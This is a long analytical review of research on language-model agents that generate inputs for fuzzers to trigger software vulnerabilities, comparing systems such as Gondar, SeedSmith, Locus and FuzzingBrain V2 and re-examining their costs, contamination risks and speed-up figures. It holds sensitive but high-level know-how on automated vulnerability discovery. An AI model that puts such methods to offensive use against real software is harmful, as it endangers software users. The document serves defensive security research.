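Fleischer and colleagues also tested two simple agents built on ReAct, a standard design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The agents received the location of the vulnerable sink but had no fuzzer. The agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered 15 vulnerabilities according to the paper's first version and 16 according to the revised one. The other used the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and triggered 12.

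| System and model | Triggered | Cost of model calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gondar, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $2,954 | $3,051 |
| Gondar, GPT-5 | 37 | $2,331 | $2,429 |
| Gondar, GLM-5 | 35 | $294 | $392 |
| Gondar, GPT-OSS-120b | 29 | $50 | $148 |
| Gondar, GPT-5-nano | 27 | $84 | $182 |
| Gondar, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26 | $110 | $208 |
| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 or 16 | $19 | $117 |
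| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12 | $1 | $99 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores, 24 hours | 8 | none | $3,264 |

The totals include $98 for three-core fuzzing, which the paper also adds to the simple agents' costs. The third flagship model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, cost $2,919 in total.

The paper concludes from the simple agents' low scores that Gondar succeeds because of its design, not the ability of the underlying model. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro can't establish this, because Gondar spent about 160 times as much on model calls as the simple agent. The simple agent spent only about 34 cents per vulnerability, so it may have stopped long before it ran out of useful things to try. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it would have triggered with repeated attempts or a larger budget.

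Other rows of the table offer better evidence for the design. Using GPT-OSS-120b, a cheaper model whose weights anyone can download, Gondar triggered 29 vulnerabilities with $50 of model calls. That is nearly twice as many as the simple agent triggered with a flagship model and $19, even though the simple agent knew where the vulnerable sink was and Gondar had to find it among thousands. The design therefore seems to contribute a good deal, though the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra spending.

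Gondar triggered 37 to 41 vulnerabilities with flagship models, compared with 26 or 27 with the two lightweight models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The reviewers worried that its best results depend on expensive models. The results with GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai internationally), largely address that concern. With GLM-5, Gondar triggered 35 vulnerabilities for $392, or about $11 each, compared with $66 to $74 each with the flagship models. FriendliAI, a company that runs AI models for customers, supported the GLM-5 experiment.

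The small Jazzer run triggered as many vulnerabilities as the large one and cost only $98. Fleischer and colleagues point out that even the most expensive version of Gondar cost less than the large run, but that is an easy standard to meet. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gondar triggered 33 more vulnerabilities than Jazzer for $2,954 in model spending, or about $90 for each additional vulnerability. With GLM-5, it triggered 27 more for $294, or about $11 each.

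### Whether the models had seen the answers

Language models are trained on public text, which may include descriptions of known vulnerabilities or even inputs that trigger them. A model that has memorized such an input could trigger the vulnerability without analyzing the code, which would give it an advantage over Jazzer.

The paper counts 32 of the 54 cases as free of this risk. The researchers injected 15 of these vulnerabilities themselves. The other 17 come from AIxCC rounds before the final, and the organisers say these were not available for training before August 2025. Among the models with a disclosed training cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the latest, July 2025. GLM-5's developer gives no date, so for that model the argument depends on the 17 cases having stayed unpublished.

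The remaining 22 cases carry some risk. For most, only descriptions or patches are public. For three, a triggering input exists for a different setting, and for one, a public input may resemble the one needed.

Fleischer and colleagues searched the agents' logs and found no catalogue numbers or distinctive strings from published exploits. They also argue that memorization can't explain Gondar's results, because the simple agents used the same models and did far worse. This second argument is weak, since a partly memorized exploit might be useless to an agent that stops early but valuable to one that can test and revise it hundreds of times.

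A worst-case calculation shows more convincingly that contamination can't explain all of Gondar's lead over Jazzer, though it may have widened it. Gondar triggered 41 cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if those included all 22 risky cases, and the model triggered every one of them from memory, the other 19 were among the 32 clean cases. Jazzer triggered only eight in the entire benchmark.

The clean cases, though, are all artificial, and the people who built Gondar injected nearly half of them. The natural vulnerabilities all have public records that might be in a model's training data. To keep the benchmark usable for testing future models, the team plans to give access only to researchers and practitioners who apply. That should limit further contamination, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

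### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 and early 2026, and all the flagship models now have successors. Zhipu has updated the GLM-5 series several times. GLM-5.3, released in August, focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that it found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. It beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in code, but did worse than Mythos on other security tests. GLM-5.4 followed in November (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026).

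Gondar would probably trigger more than 41 of the vulnerabilities with a current model, but how much the fuzzer would still contribute is harder to predict. Of the sinks at which the triggering agent's work led to success, the short fuzzing stage was responsible for 8 of 15 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 4 of 32 with GPT-5, which suggests that the fuzzer has less to finish when the model is stronger. But it was responsible for 9 of 28 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which triggered the most vulnerabilities overall.

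## Which inputs the agents could not produce

In its best run, Gondar failed to trigger 13 of the 54 vulnerabilities. Fleischer and colleagues read logs of unsuccessful attempts and sorted the failures by what stopped the agent.

Sorting failures this way shows where a method stops, but it is weaker evidence of why, because nobody removes the obstacle and reruns the attempt to see whether the agent would then succeed. A failure can also have several causes, and whoever reads the log has to choose one. The sorting doesn't show how long a limit will last either, because a newer model, or the same model with more attempts, might succeed.

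It also matters which part of the system failed:

- The model may have the relevant code in front of it and misread it, or write a malformed input.
- The static analysis, which maps the program's function calls without running it, may give the model a wrong or incomplete map.
- The harness may pass inputs to the program in a form that is hard to work out, or never call the vulnerable code.

Only the model's own errors are evidence about what language models can do.

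### Vulnerabilities that no model triggered

Eleven vulnerabilities remained untriggered with all seven models. Fleischer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the complexity of the inputs:

- Four need a common file format with non-standard changes.
- Three need several interactions in the right order as well as a complex format.
- Two need a mixture of formats, such as image data inside a web page.
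- Two need complicated serialised objects (Java objects stored as bytes), for example several of them in one input.

Gondar handled many of these requirements when they came one at a time. It triggered 35 vulnerabilities that Jazzer had missed with fifty cores. Of these, 12 needed archives, six needed XML and nine needed more specialised formats, such as vector graphics. A few others needed several interactions or a matching hash. Most of the 11 vulnerabilities that remained untriggered combine such requirements or depart from the usual form of a format. Models are trained mostly on ordinary files, so irregular ones may well be harder for them to produce, but Fleischer and colleagues did not test this.

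Reaching the sink was probably not the main difficulty for most of the 11, since Jazzer had already reached seven of those sinks in its fifty-core run. Fleischer and colleagues don't consider these limits fundamental, and suggest that better models or specialised tools could overcome them.

### Call chains the agent could not follow

The agent that reaches sinks failed on 35 of 88 call chains when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 20 cases the obstacle was an indirect call, where the program chooses which function to call at runtime. Fleischer and colleagues attribute eight more failures to barriers in static analysis, such as a variable or class that the agent could not trace. Only seven failed because of the input format.

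Two of those seven involved XML. The other five involved FuzzedDataProvider, a helper that harnesses use to split the fuzzer's bytes into numbers, strings and other values. To control what the program receives, the agent has to work out how the helper will divide the bytes, so the difficulty comes more from the harness than from the program's input format.

It is less clear that the other 28 were all failures of static analysis. Sometimes the analysis was plainly at fault. In the GPT-5 run, Fleischer and colleagues blame the map of function calls for six vulnerabilities whose sinks the agent never reached. These appear to correspond to four projects in which the analysis found no call chain, so the agent wrote no inputs. Because such cases can't appear among the 88 chains, counting only those chains understates how often the analysis fails.

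A model can still get past an indirect call by reading the source code. Zhu and colleagues describe a flaw in Poppler, a PDF library, where static analysis could not determine which of several drawing functions the program would call. SeedSmith's model worked out the route to the flaw and could also follow the PDF format well enough to build the input.

Gondar's results also depended on the model. On the same 88 chains, the other six models left between 41 and 54 unsolved. Stopping early may explain part of this gap. GPT-5 stopped after two inputs on 23 of its 41 unsolved chains and GLM-5 on 32 of its 44, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped that early on only two chains.

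### Failed attempts to trigger a vulnerability

The largest set contains 182 failed attempts by the agent meant to trigger vulnerabilities. The set combines results from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Obstacle | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Input format: serialised objects | 55 |
| Input format: specific to one project | 43 |
| Input format: compiled Java code | 15 |
| Input format: one format inside another | 9 |
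| Detector condition: deserialisation | 22 |
| Detector condition: injection into queries on XML documents | 15 |
| Detector condition: making a server send a request | 10 |
| Detector condition: other | 13 |

Input formats account for 122 of the failures and detector conditions for 60. As many as 77 concern objects that a program rebuilds from bytes. All the models had trouble with unsafe deserialisation, because the input must be a complex binary object that also sets off Jazzer's detector.

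Malformed input was also the obstacle that agents overcame most often. Fleischer and colleagues examined 97 inputs that triggered a vulnerability and classified the errors the agents had corrected to produce them. In 37 cases the agent had broken the rules of the input format, in 22 its script had a programming error, and in 14 it had not yet met the detector's condition. The rest involved the wrong kind of attack, a wrong file path or an incomplete series of steps. Agents can therefore often repair malformed input, but they have much more trouble with serialised objects and project-specific formats.

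The 182 failures are only a rough guide to which inputs the agents could not produce. The paper's table of attempts lists 123 failures for the two models, or 175 including attempts that the fuzzer later completed, and neither figure matches the 182. Flash Lite, the weaker model, accounts for 79 of the 123. The table also covers 51 sinks for Flash Lite, but that version of Gondar reached only 36 vulnerable ones, so some of the failures probably happened at sinks with no known vulnerability. One difficult sink can also account for many failures.

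### XML documents and filtered paths

The two examples of semantic constraints that stopped Jazzer were typed XML documents and paths that must get past an input filter. The agents did well with XML. Gondar triggered six XML cases, including four whose sinks Jazzer had never reached, even with fifty cores. XML may still play a part in some of the 11 missed vulnerabilities, since the paper doesn't name the common file formats involved.

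The GPT-5 version also triggered most of the path traversals it reached, and for nine of the 97 successful inputs, the agent first tried a wrong path and then corrected it. But Fleischer and colleagues group their results by type of weakness and don't say how many of these programs filtered the path, so their figures can't show how often an agent gets past a filter.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of the AIxCC final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* and found that competing systems had solved several cases that ordinary fuzzing had not. In these cases, the program transformed a path before using it, for instance by decoding it or normalising its characters.

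### FuzzingBrain V2

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor to one of the competition systems on the 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final. Some of the system's agents list and check suspicious places in the code, and another writes scripts that build inputs to trigger each one. A fuzzer mutates the inputs that fail, while a second fuzzer runs in the background on seeds from the agents.

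FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40, 21 of them through its background fuzzer. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, had found 29, and the first version of FuzzingBrain had found 14. But V2 used newer models, and Sheng and colleagues specified which harness and bug detector to use for each challenge, while the competition teams had to search many combinations. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found 26 with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

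To produce most of the difficult inputs, V2 had to see where execution went. The full system found nine of the 12 vulnerabilities that Sheng and colleagues classed as hard. Without its tools for observing the program as it ran, it found 28 vulnerabilities in total, only one of them hard. Without the fuzzer that tests and mutates the agents' inputs, it found 19, none of them hard. Without the background fuzzer, it found only one fewer than the full system.

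Sheng and colleagues also used V2 on open-source projects, where it found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of them when the paper appeared. (The abstract gives a different count, 29 vulnerabilities in 12 projects.)

V2 missed one vulnerability each in libavif, libexif, systemd and shadowsocks. The four runs on these projects cost about $980, more than half of the $1,786 spent on the whole test. Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the vulnerabilities are complex and need deeper analysis.

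For three of the four, Zhang and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation. They list the libavif, systemd and shadowsocks cases among those that ordinary fuzzing could find, using 16 cores for up to six hours per harness. Systems in the competition missed such cases because of practical problems:

- The libavif harness used a non-standard setup that some systems could not run.
- The systemd flaw caused a crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran each input once threw away inputs that worked.
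- The shadowsocks flaw was one of five similar errors in the same function, and systems mistook them for duplicates.

V2 may have had similar problems. Sheng and colleagues explain three failures without naming the vulnerabilities. One vulnerability needed several inputs, which V2 can't combine. In another case, V2 found a similar but shallower bug and stopped. The third depended on internal program states that the static analysis could not reconstruct. The first explanation fits the systemd flaw, and the second fits the shadowsocks flaw, which V2 found after Sheng and colleagues switched off the agent that checks suspicious places. At least two of the four misses therefore look like limits of the surrounding system rather than of the models.

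### Newer models on the same tasks

V2 triggered two vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program, that no AIxCC finalist had found. To trigger them, an input has to pass through several encryption or encoding steps, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models' errors built up from one step to the next. V2 took 67 and 100 minutes, at a cost of $111 and $130. In one case it read the encryption scheme in the source code and reproduced it after 108 rounds of trial and error. Newer models can't fully explain V2's success, because Claude Code used one of the same models and found neither vulnerability.

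*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared successive models more directly. It gave agents 60 branches in C and C++ programs and asked for an input that would make the program take each one. The agents could check how close an input had come. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, succeeded on 14 branches, and GLM-5.2, released ten weeks later, succeeded on 25. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 18 and Qwen3.8-Max on 33. Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3 both succeeded on 21.

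GLM-5.1 also did better with more reasoning, succeeding on 15 branches at its low setting and 23 at its high one. Each model tried each branch only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the larger gains suggest that a list of failures can go out of date within months.

This benchmark's test records how far execution got, so nobody has to interpret a log. Across seven models, agents took the branch in 153 of 420 attempts. In 163 they reached the right function but did not satisfy the branch's condition, and in 104 they never reached the function. Reaching the function without taking the branch resembles reaching a sink without triggering the vulnerability, although taking a branch doesn't require anything unsafe to happen. Kimi-K3 was an exception to the overall pattern, because it failed to reach the function in 29 attempts and reached it but failed to satisfy the condition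 in only 10.

Other studies point to misread code as a common cause of failure. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) examines 13 cases in which agents failed to reproduce known Linux kernel bugs from their patches. Eight failed because the agent misunderstood the cause of the bug or understood only part of it, three because of the test environment, and two because the agent could not time its actions to fit a brief window. In one case, an agent that read the relevant part of the kernel triggered the bug, while agents that read mainly its interface definitions failed. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports, from a sample of 200 runs of Claude Opus 4.5, that agents that did not understand a vulnerability often resorted to arbitrary inputs and made little use of the available feedback.

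### Harness limits and faulty tests

Every vulnerability in Gondar's benchmark has a working harness, but in practice a harness may never call the vulnerable code. Sheng and colleagues describe a flaw in a text-conversion library whose existing harness always provided enough memory for the output. The flaw appeared only in a variant of the function the harness tested, in which the caller chooses how much memory to provide. V2 wrote a new harness for this variant and found the flaw within 12 minutes.

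A harness can also be hard to use even when it leads to the vulnerable code. One harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, exposes six vulnerabilities that make the program hang or run out of memory. Zhang and colleagues found that once a fuzzer had triggered a hang near the start, it kept triggering the same one and never reached some of the deeper bugs. If no bug detector covers a flaw, even an input that triggers it counts as a failure.

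A benchmark can wrongly count an input as a failure. CyberGym gives an agent a program's source code and a description of a past vulnerability, and asks for an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 338 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. In 205 of these, the repaired version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so an input that triggers it can crash both versions and be counted as a failure.

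GLM-5.3 failed 221 of the 1,507 tasks. In 149 of those failures, its input crashed both the vulnerable and the repaired versions. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the model's passing inputs had triggered a different defect from the intended one, and they could not decide about another ten. Excluding all 99 lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Ding and Wu relied on a language model for many of these judgments and say that the results still need independent checking.

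## Seeds written by an agent before fuzzing starts

Gondar's agents and fuzzer exchange inputs throughout the test. SeedSmith's agents instead write their seeds before fuzzing starts, and any fuzzer that accepts seeds can use them. But these agents never see what the fuzzer finds, so they can't build on any of its inputs that reach the sink.

Zhu and colleagues designed SeedSmith to overcome two obstacles for directed fuzzers, indirect calls and crash preconditions. It is meant for C and C++ programs that already have a harness, and the tester has to name the sink.

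### Indirect calls

A music player might have a separate decoding function for each file format. When it opens a file, it stores the address of the right function and later calls the function at that address. The line that makes this indirect call doesn't name the function, so source-code analysis may miss the connection and give a directed fuzzer no route to the sink.

One workaround is to link the call to every function that takes the right types of argument. This adds routes that don't exist and can still miss real ones. Other fuzzers fill in the map by running the program. *FishFuzz* (2022) describes an earlier fuzzer that began with a special fuzzing session to observe where indirect calls led. FishFuzz itself waits until a seed passes through an indirect call, then estimates the remaining distance from the functions on the other side. Both methods need an input that passes through the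 call.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a memory error planted in the web server nginx for AIxCC. Execution reaches the faulty function only through a chain of indirect calls, and only if the request has a certain option in one of its headers. AFLRun, a recent directed fuzzer, did not reach the function in 24 hours. SeedSmith's agent found the code that parses the header and traced the value it sets to the condition guarding the function, which showed what the request had to contain.

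A model can also guide the fuzzer and leave it to find the input. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) uses a model to predict the call stack at the target, and the fuzzer uses that prediction to direct its search. The predicted call stacks sped up fuzzing almost as much as the true ones did.

### Crash preconditions

A crash precondition is something that must be true of the input before the fault can occur. The example in the SeedSmith paper comes from OpenJPEG, a library for JPEG 2000 images. This format can divide an image into rectangular tiles. The program makes the call that crashes only if six conditions hold together:

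- The image has exactly one tile.
- The grid of tiles starts at the origin.
- The left edge of the output area is at zero.
- The top edge is also at zero.
- The right edge matches the width of the tile.
- The bottom edge matches its height.

(The first two conditions each combine two comparisons, so the code makes eight in all.)

AFLRun reached the function containing these conditions but did not satisfy all of them within 24 hours. Coverage feedback may help a little, because compilers often turn each comparison into its own branch, as in LLVM's toy program. But the fuzzer still has to correct one number without making another wrong or the file invalid. One of SeedSmith's scripts uses a standard imaging library to draw a circle and a square and save the picture. The library writes the file's structure, so the numbers are consistent from the start.

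The paper's results include one OpenJPEG bug, presumably this one. AFL++, the widely used successor to AFL, triggered it in about six minutes on average with SeedSmith's seeds and never with the default ones. AFLRun did not trigger it with either set of seeds.

Even when fuzzers can easily reach faulty code, they often struggle to meet the conditions that trigger the bug. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *PBFuzz* that the seeds supplied with the Magma benchmark already reach the faulty code for 60 of its bugs. For one of these, in libxml2, AFL++ still needed about 20 hours to trigger the bug and succeeded in only six of ten trials.

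### How SeedSmith writes the seeds

SeedSmith works in three stages:

1. It builds the program with a bug detector and uses CodeQL to map the function calls. If there are many routes from the harness to the sink, it keeps the parts they share and replaces the rest with a placeholder that the agent can look into later.
2. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reads the harness, the sink function and the route, if there is one. It then searches the code for whatever is missing. The search tool returns the whole function or type definition around a match, instead of a few lines. The agent finishes with a report that gives one complete route, the conditions for the crash and a plan for the seeds.
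3. A second agent, using the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, reads only the report and writes scripts that build inputs. SeedSmith runs the inputs and tells the agent what happened, for up to ten rounds. It stops early if an input crashes the program. Otherwise it keeps the inputs from every round as seeds.

CodeQL failed for the Poppler flaw described earlier, so the agent started without a call path from the harness to the faulty function. It made three searches to work out how that function could crash and three to trace the path. One of the resulting seeds crashed the program immediately.

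Letting the agent search the code on its own seems to help. Zeng and colleagues also asked models for a triggering input in a single step, giving them code that static analysis had selected. This worked for 16 of 129 Magma vulnerabilities.

### Results on Magma

Zhu and colleagues tested four fuzzers on 23 Magma bugs in eight programs. For each bug, they ran each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours on one core with the default seeds, then repeated the runs with SeedSmith's seeds added. Together, the fuzzers triggered 20 bugs with the default seeds and 22 with the combined set. For five of the 22, the program crashed on one of the agent's seeds before the fuzzer mutated anything.

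| Fuzzer | Bugs triggered, default seeds | Bugs triggered, combined seeds | Published mean speed-up | Mean speed-up without the five immediate crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 17 | 19 | 11.51× | 1.14× |
| FairFuzz | 8 | 10 | 12.29× | 1.06× |
| AFLGo | 15 | 17 | 14.66× | 1.79× |
| AFLRun | 20 | 22 | 13.15× | 2.21× |

The last column is a recalculation from the paper's table of times.

Each fuzzer triggered two more bugs with the added seeds, while switching fuzzers changed the number of bugs triggered by up to 12. Hazimeh and colleagues found a similar spread in their own Magma test, where AFL++ triggered 40 bugs and libFuzzer 10.

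The two bugs that no fuzzer triggered with the default seeds are weak evidence that SeedSmith extends what fuzzers can find. One is in Poppler, which crashed immediately on an agent's seed, but AFL++ triggered the same bug with Magma's own seeds in 18.8 hours when Zeng and colleagues ran it. Only AFLRun triggered the other, in SQLite, with a mean time of 23.25 hours. This mean counts a failed trial as 24 hours, and the reported p-value of 0.18 is what one success in ten trials would give, so the result could easily have been luck.

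Default seeds can also keep fuzzers from finding a bug. The fuzzers missed only one bug with the combined set, also in Poppler, and three of them found it when they had only SeedSmith's seeds. FairFuzz took about two hours on average. But dropping the default seeds can also cause a fuzzer to miss bugs. AFLRun normally triggered one PHP bug in 11 minutes, but never triggered it in ten trials with SeedSmith's seeds alone.

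### The 11.51× speed-up

To get the speed-up for one bug, Zhu and colleagues divide the mean time with default seeds by the mean time with the combined seeds. They then take the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together and takes the root:

G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₂₃)^(1/23).

This is a sensible way to average ratios, because a bug that takes half as long cancels out one that takes twice as long. But a seed that crashes the program immediately leaves no fuzzing time to divide by, so the paper counts the time as one second. If AFL++ had previously run for 24 hours without triggering the bug, the ratio is 86,400.

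With AFL++, the five immediate crashes have ratios between about 11,900 and 86,400. They would bring the overall mean to 10.4 even if the new seeds had made no difference to the other 18 bugs, whose mean ratio is only 1.14. These means assign a ratio of 1 to three bugs that AFL++ never triggered with either seed set. The paper says it leaves such bugs out, but its reported mean of 11.51 can be reproduced only by counting them as 1. Leaving them out would raise the overall mean to 16.6 and the mean for the other 15 bugs to 1.18.

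Counting these five crashes as one second each has a large effect on the mean. Counting them as ten seconds would lower it from 11.5 to 7. Including the time SeedSmith needed to write the seeds, which was between 8 and 17 minutes for these bugs, would be more realistic and lowers the mean to about 2.8.

In *LIBAFLGO*, Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) criticise similar practices in research on directed fuzzing. They found that papers often leave out preparation time and replace unknown times with arbitrary values. When they rebuilt several directed fuzzing methods on a modern fuzzer, none did better overall than the same fuzzer without direction.

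The recalculation shows that with AFL++ the agents did most of the work. They triggered five bugs themselves, and their seeds made little difference to how quickly AFL++ triggered the rest. On six bugs AFL++ did worse:

- One in PHP took 14.1 hours instead of 12.7.
- One in libpng, an image library, took 22.8 hours before and did not crash at all with the new seeds.
- One in libsndfile, an audio library, took 74 minutes instead of 58.
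- Three in SQLite took 88 minutes instead of 53, 12.4 hours instead of 10, and 23.9 hours instead of 23.5.

These slowdowns could all be due to chance, and so could most of the improvements. The paper reports that SeedSmith made AFL++ significantly faster on ten bugs, but that count matches the runs with SeedSmith's seeds alone. With the combined seeds, AFL++ was significantly faster on seven: the five immediate crashes and two bugs in LibTIFF, another image library.

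Those two LibTIFF bugs are the best evidence that an agent's seed can help a fuzzer even when the seed doesn't trigger the bug. AFLRun's mean time to trigger the bug fell from 17.4 hours to 5 minutes on one and from 14.3 hours to 22 minutes on the other. The agents' seeds must have been close enough to triggering the bugs that only a few mutations were needed.

### Results on ARVO

ARVO is a collection of real memory errors that OSS-Fuzz found in open-source projects. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 at random and kept the 115 that they could build for both AFL++ and AFLRun. They again ran ten 24-hour trials for each setup. Adding SeedSmith's seeds to the default seeds increased the number of bugs triggered from 26 to 38 for AFL++ and from 37 to 44 for AFLRun.

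With the added seeds, the two fuzzers triggered 16 bugs that neither had triggered with the default seeds alone. The paper presents this as SeedSmith's main contribution. But its table also shows eight bugs that they triggered only without the added seeds. In total, they triggered 51 bugs with the added seeds and 43 without them, a net gain of eight.

Chance probably explains some of the new bugs and some of the lost ones. Ten of the 16 new bugs have mean times above 18 hours, so the fuzzers triggered them late or only in some trials. The eight lost bugs had similar times. The other six new bugs are less likely to be due to chance. Three caused immediate crashes, in PHP, the 3D-model library Assimp and the telephony library PJSIP, and the other three took between a few minutes and several hours to trigger with the faster fuzzer.

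On the bugs that a fuzzer triggered with both sets of seeds, the mean speed-up was 1.46 for AFL++ and 1.71 for AFLRun. Neither result was statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues think SeedSmith added more on ARVO than on Magma because ARVO's default seeds were sparser and less carefully chosen. If so, some of the improvement may have come from better sample files, regardless of the sink. *SeedAIchemy* (Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find suitable files on the internet, without targeting a particular bug. These files performed about as well as a hand-built corpus. The SeedSmith experiment did not test the default seeds with such files added, which would have shown how much of the gain on ARVO depended on studying the sink.

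### Cost, ablations and limits

SeedSmith cost $5.28 and took 11 minutes per Magma bug on average. Nearly all the money went on the analysis, with each report costing $1.71 and each seed about half a cent. At the cloud prices in the Gondar paper, about five cents per core-hour, $5.28 would pay for more than four 24-hour fuzzing runs on the single cores Zhu and colleagues used. They therefore seem wrong to call the expense negligible beside one such run, and to say that even the most expensive bug, at $12.01, cost less than an hour of computing. The money may still be well spent, since extra computing power does little for bugs that need particular content.

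The paper's ablations cover the eight Magma bugs for which CodeQL worked. Without the route from CodeQL, AFL++ took 30 times as long by the geometric mean. Most of this slowdown again comes from three bugs that crashed immediately in the full version. For the other bugs that AFL++ triggered, it took about 1.4 times as long on average. But the route did matter for one Poppler bug, which no fuzzer triggered without it.

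Replacing the search tool with plain text search made AFL++ three times slower on average. On libsndfile, however, the agents using plain search wrote a seed that caused a crash immediately, while AFL++ needed 7.6 hours with the seeds they wrote using the search tool. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the tool led the agent to explore unnecessary paths on a simple target.

The result may also have been luck. The same five bugs crash immediately with all four fuzzers, so the fuzzers appear to have shared one set of seeds per bug. If so, the ten trials average out random variation in the fuzzing but not in the seeds the agents wrote. A second set of seeds might have immediately crashed on three bugs or on seven, which would change the published speed-up enormously.

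The paper lists three limits:

- The seeds are less likely to work if the model misunderstands the cause of the bug.
- The experiments name as the sink the function where the program crashed, though the actual mistake may be in another function.
- SeedSmith needs another tool to choose sinks when nobody knows where the vulnerabilities are.

Zhu and colleagues included the seed-writing tool SeedSmith in their AIxCC entry. In the final, its seeds triggered 20 targets directly and helped fuzzers reach seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, four of which no other team found. The bugs in Magma and ARVO are public, so the models may have seen descriptions of them in training, a limitation the paper doesn't list. This concern doesn't apply to the seven vulnerabilities from the final, which had no public descriptions.

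### Locus: checks instead of seeds

An agent can also help the fuzzer recognise progress without writing any inputs itself. *Locus* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has an agent add checks to the program being tested. Each check tests a condition that must be true partway through execution for the bug to occur. If the condition is false, the program stops at once and the fuzzer moves on to the next input. If it is true, the run takes a new branch, which coverage feedback registers as progress.

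One example is a flaw in libpng. A PNG file is a series of blocks, and the faulty function handles an optional block that lists the image's colours, so a file without this block can't trigger the bug. The parser has a separate branch for each kind of block, but all these branches appear equally far from the faulty function, so a directed fuzzer doesn't favour files with a colour list.

Locus first placed a check just before the faulty function, where it was almost useless because the program already made a similar check. Locus then moved the check earlier. The format requires the colour list to come before the pixels, so a run can stop as soon as the parser reaches the pixels without having read a list. With this check, AFLGo triggered the bug in 2.5 hours instead of 20.

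A wrong check would make the fuzzer throw away the very inputs it needs. If ψ is the condition for the bug and φ is the check, then every program state s must satisfy

ψ(s) ⇒ φ(s).

Locus looks for counterexamples with symbolic execution, which is related to the concolic execution described earlier. If it finds a path that fails the check and still triggers the bug, the agent has to revise the check. The search can't cover every path through a large program, so a check may be wrong even if Locus finds no counterexample.

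For one LibTIFF bug, the checks helped only when they were validated. AFL++ took 43 minutes to trigger the bug without checks, 9.4 hours with checks that Locus had moved but not validated, and 11 minutes with validated checks.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested Locus with eight fuzzers on 28 Magma bugs, at a cost of $0.72 per bug. They report an arithmetic mean speed-up of 15.3x for AFL++, but most of that comes from a 290x speed-up on one libsndfile bug. The geometric mean is about 3.5x and the median is 2.1x.

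Locus's improvement is still much more evenly spread than SeedSmith's, whose median speedup with AFL++ was 1.03. Locus made AFL++ at least slightly faster on all 28 bugs. AFL++ already triggered all 28 without Locus, so it had none left to gain, but AFLGo triggered five more with Locus than without it.

Locus also helped find new bugs in VLC, libarchive and libming, which process media and archive files. AFL++ triggered all seven bugs reported in the first version of the paper when used with Locus, and only two without it. This comparison favours Locus because fuzzers had found these bugs with its help. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2026) raise the total to nine in the conference version, and three of the nine had draft patches.

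Zhu, Gritti and colleagues compared SeedSmith with Locus on 23 Magma bugs. They report that AFL++ triggered 19 bugs with SeedSmith, 8 with Locus and 17 without either tool, while AFLGo triggered 17 with SeedSmith and 7 with Locus. But the paper gives times with Locus for only 8 bugs, all of which AFL++ triggered. The Locus totals therefore seem to count the other 15 as failures, even though the paper shows no Locus results for them.

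The eight shared bugs allow a fairer comparison. AFL++ was fastest with SeedSmith on six of them, triggering three of those immediately. With Locus, it was slower than plain AFL++ on five of the eight, which contradicts the Locus paper. The Locus paper reports that Locus cut the time to trigger one LibTIFF bug from 43 minutes to 11, but in this comparison the time rose from 3.3 hours to 12.9. Faulty checks could cause such a slowdown, but the comparison doesn't identify the reason. The two papers' baselines also differ widely. Plain AFL++ triggered one libxml2 bug in 40 minutes in the Locus experiments and in 8.8 hours in SeedSmith's, so the speed-ups they report can't be compared directly.

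## Generators written by an agent, and whether coverage feedback still helps

SeedSmith's agents write a fixed set of seeds. An agent can instead write a generator, which makes a new valid input each time it runs, without further model calls during testing. Gentoo, which Vikram built with Rohan Padhye at Carnegie Mellon University, takes this approach, and its cheapest configuration cost $7.54 in model calls per generator. At 100 inputs a second, a typical speed for one of the programs tested, such a generator makes over a million inputs in three hours, or more than 140,000 per dollar. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that counting only the test cases a model writes directly would miss this reuse.

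### A rule in place of a lucky mutation

ChocoPy is a small, typed version of Python for teaching people to build compilers. One check in its compiler runs only if a program has a subclass that redefines an inherited method. A further branch runs only if the two methods have different type signatures. For example, a class Animal might have a method "legs" that returns a number, while its subclass Dog redefines "legs" to return text.

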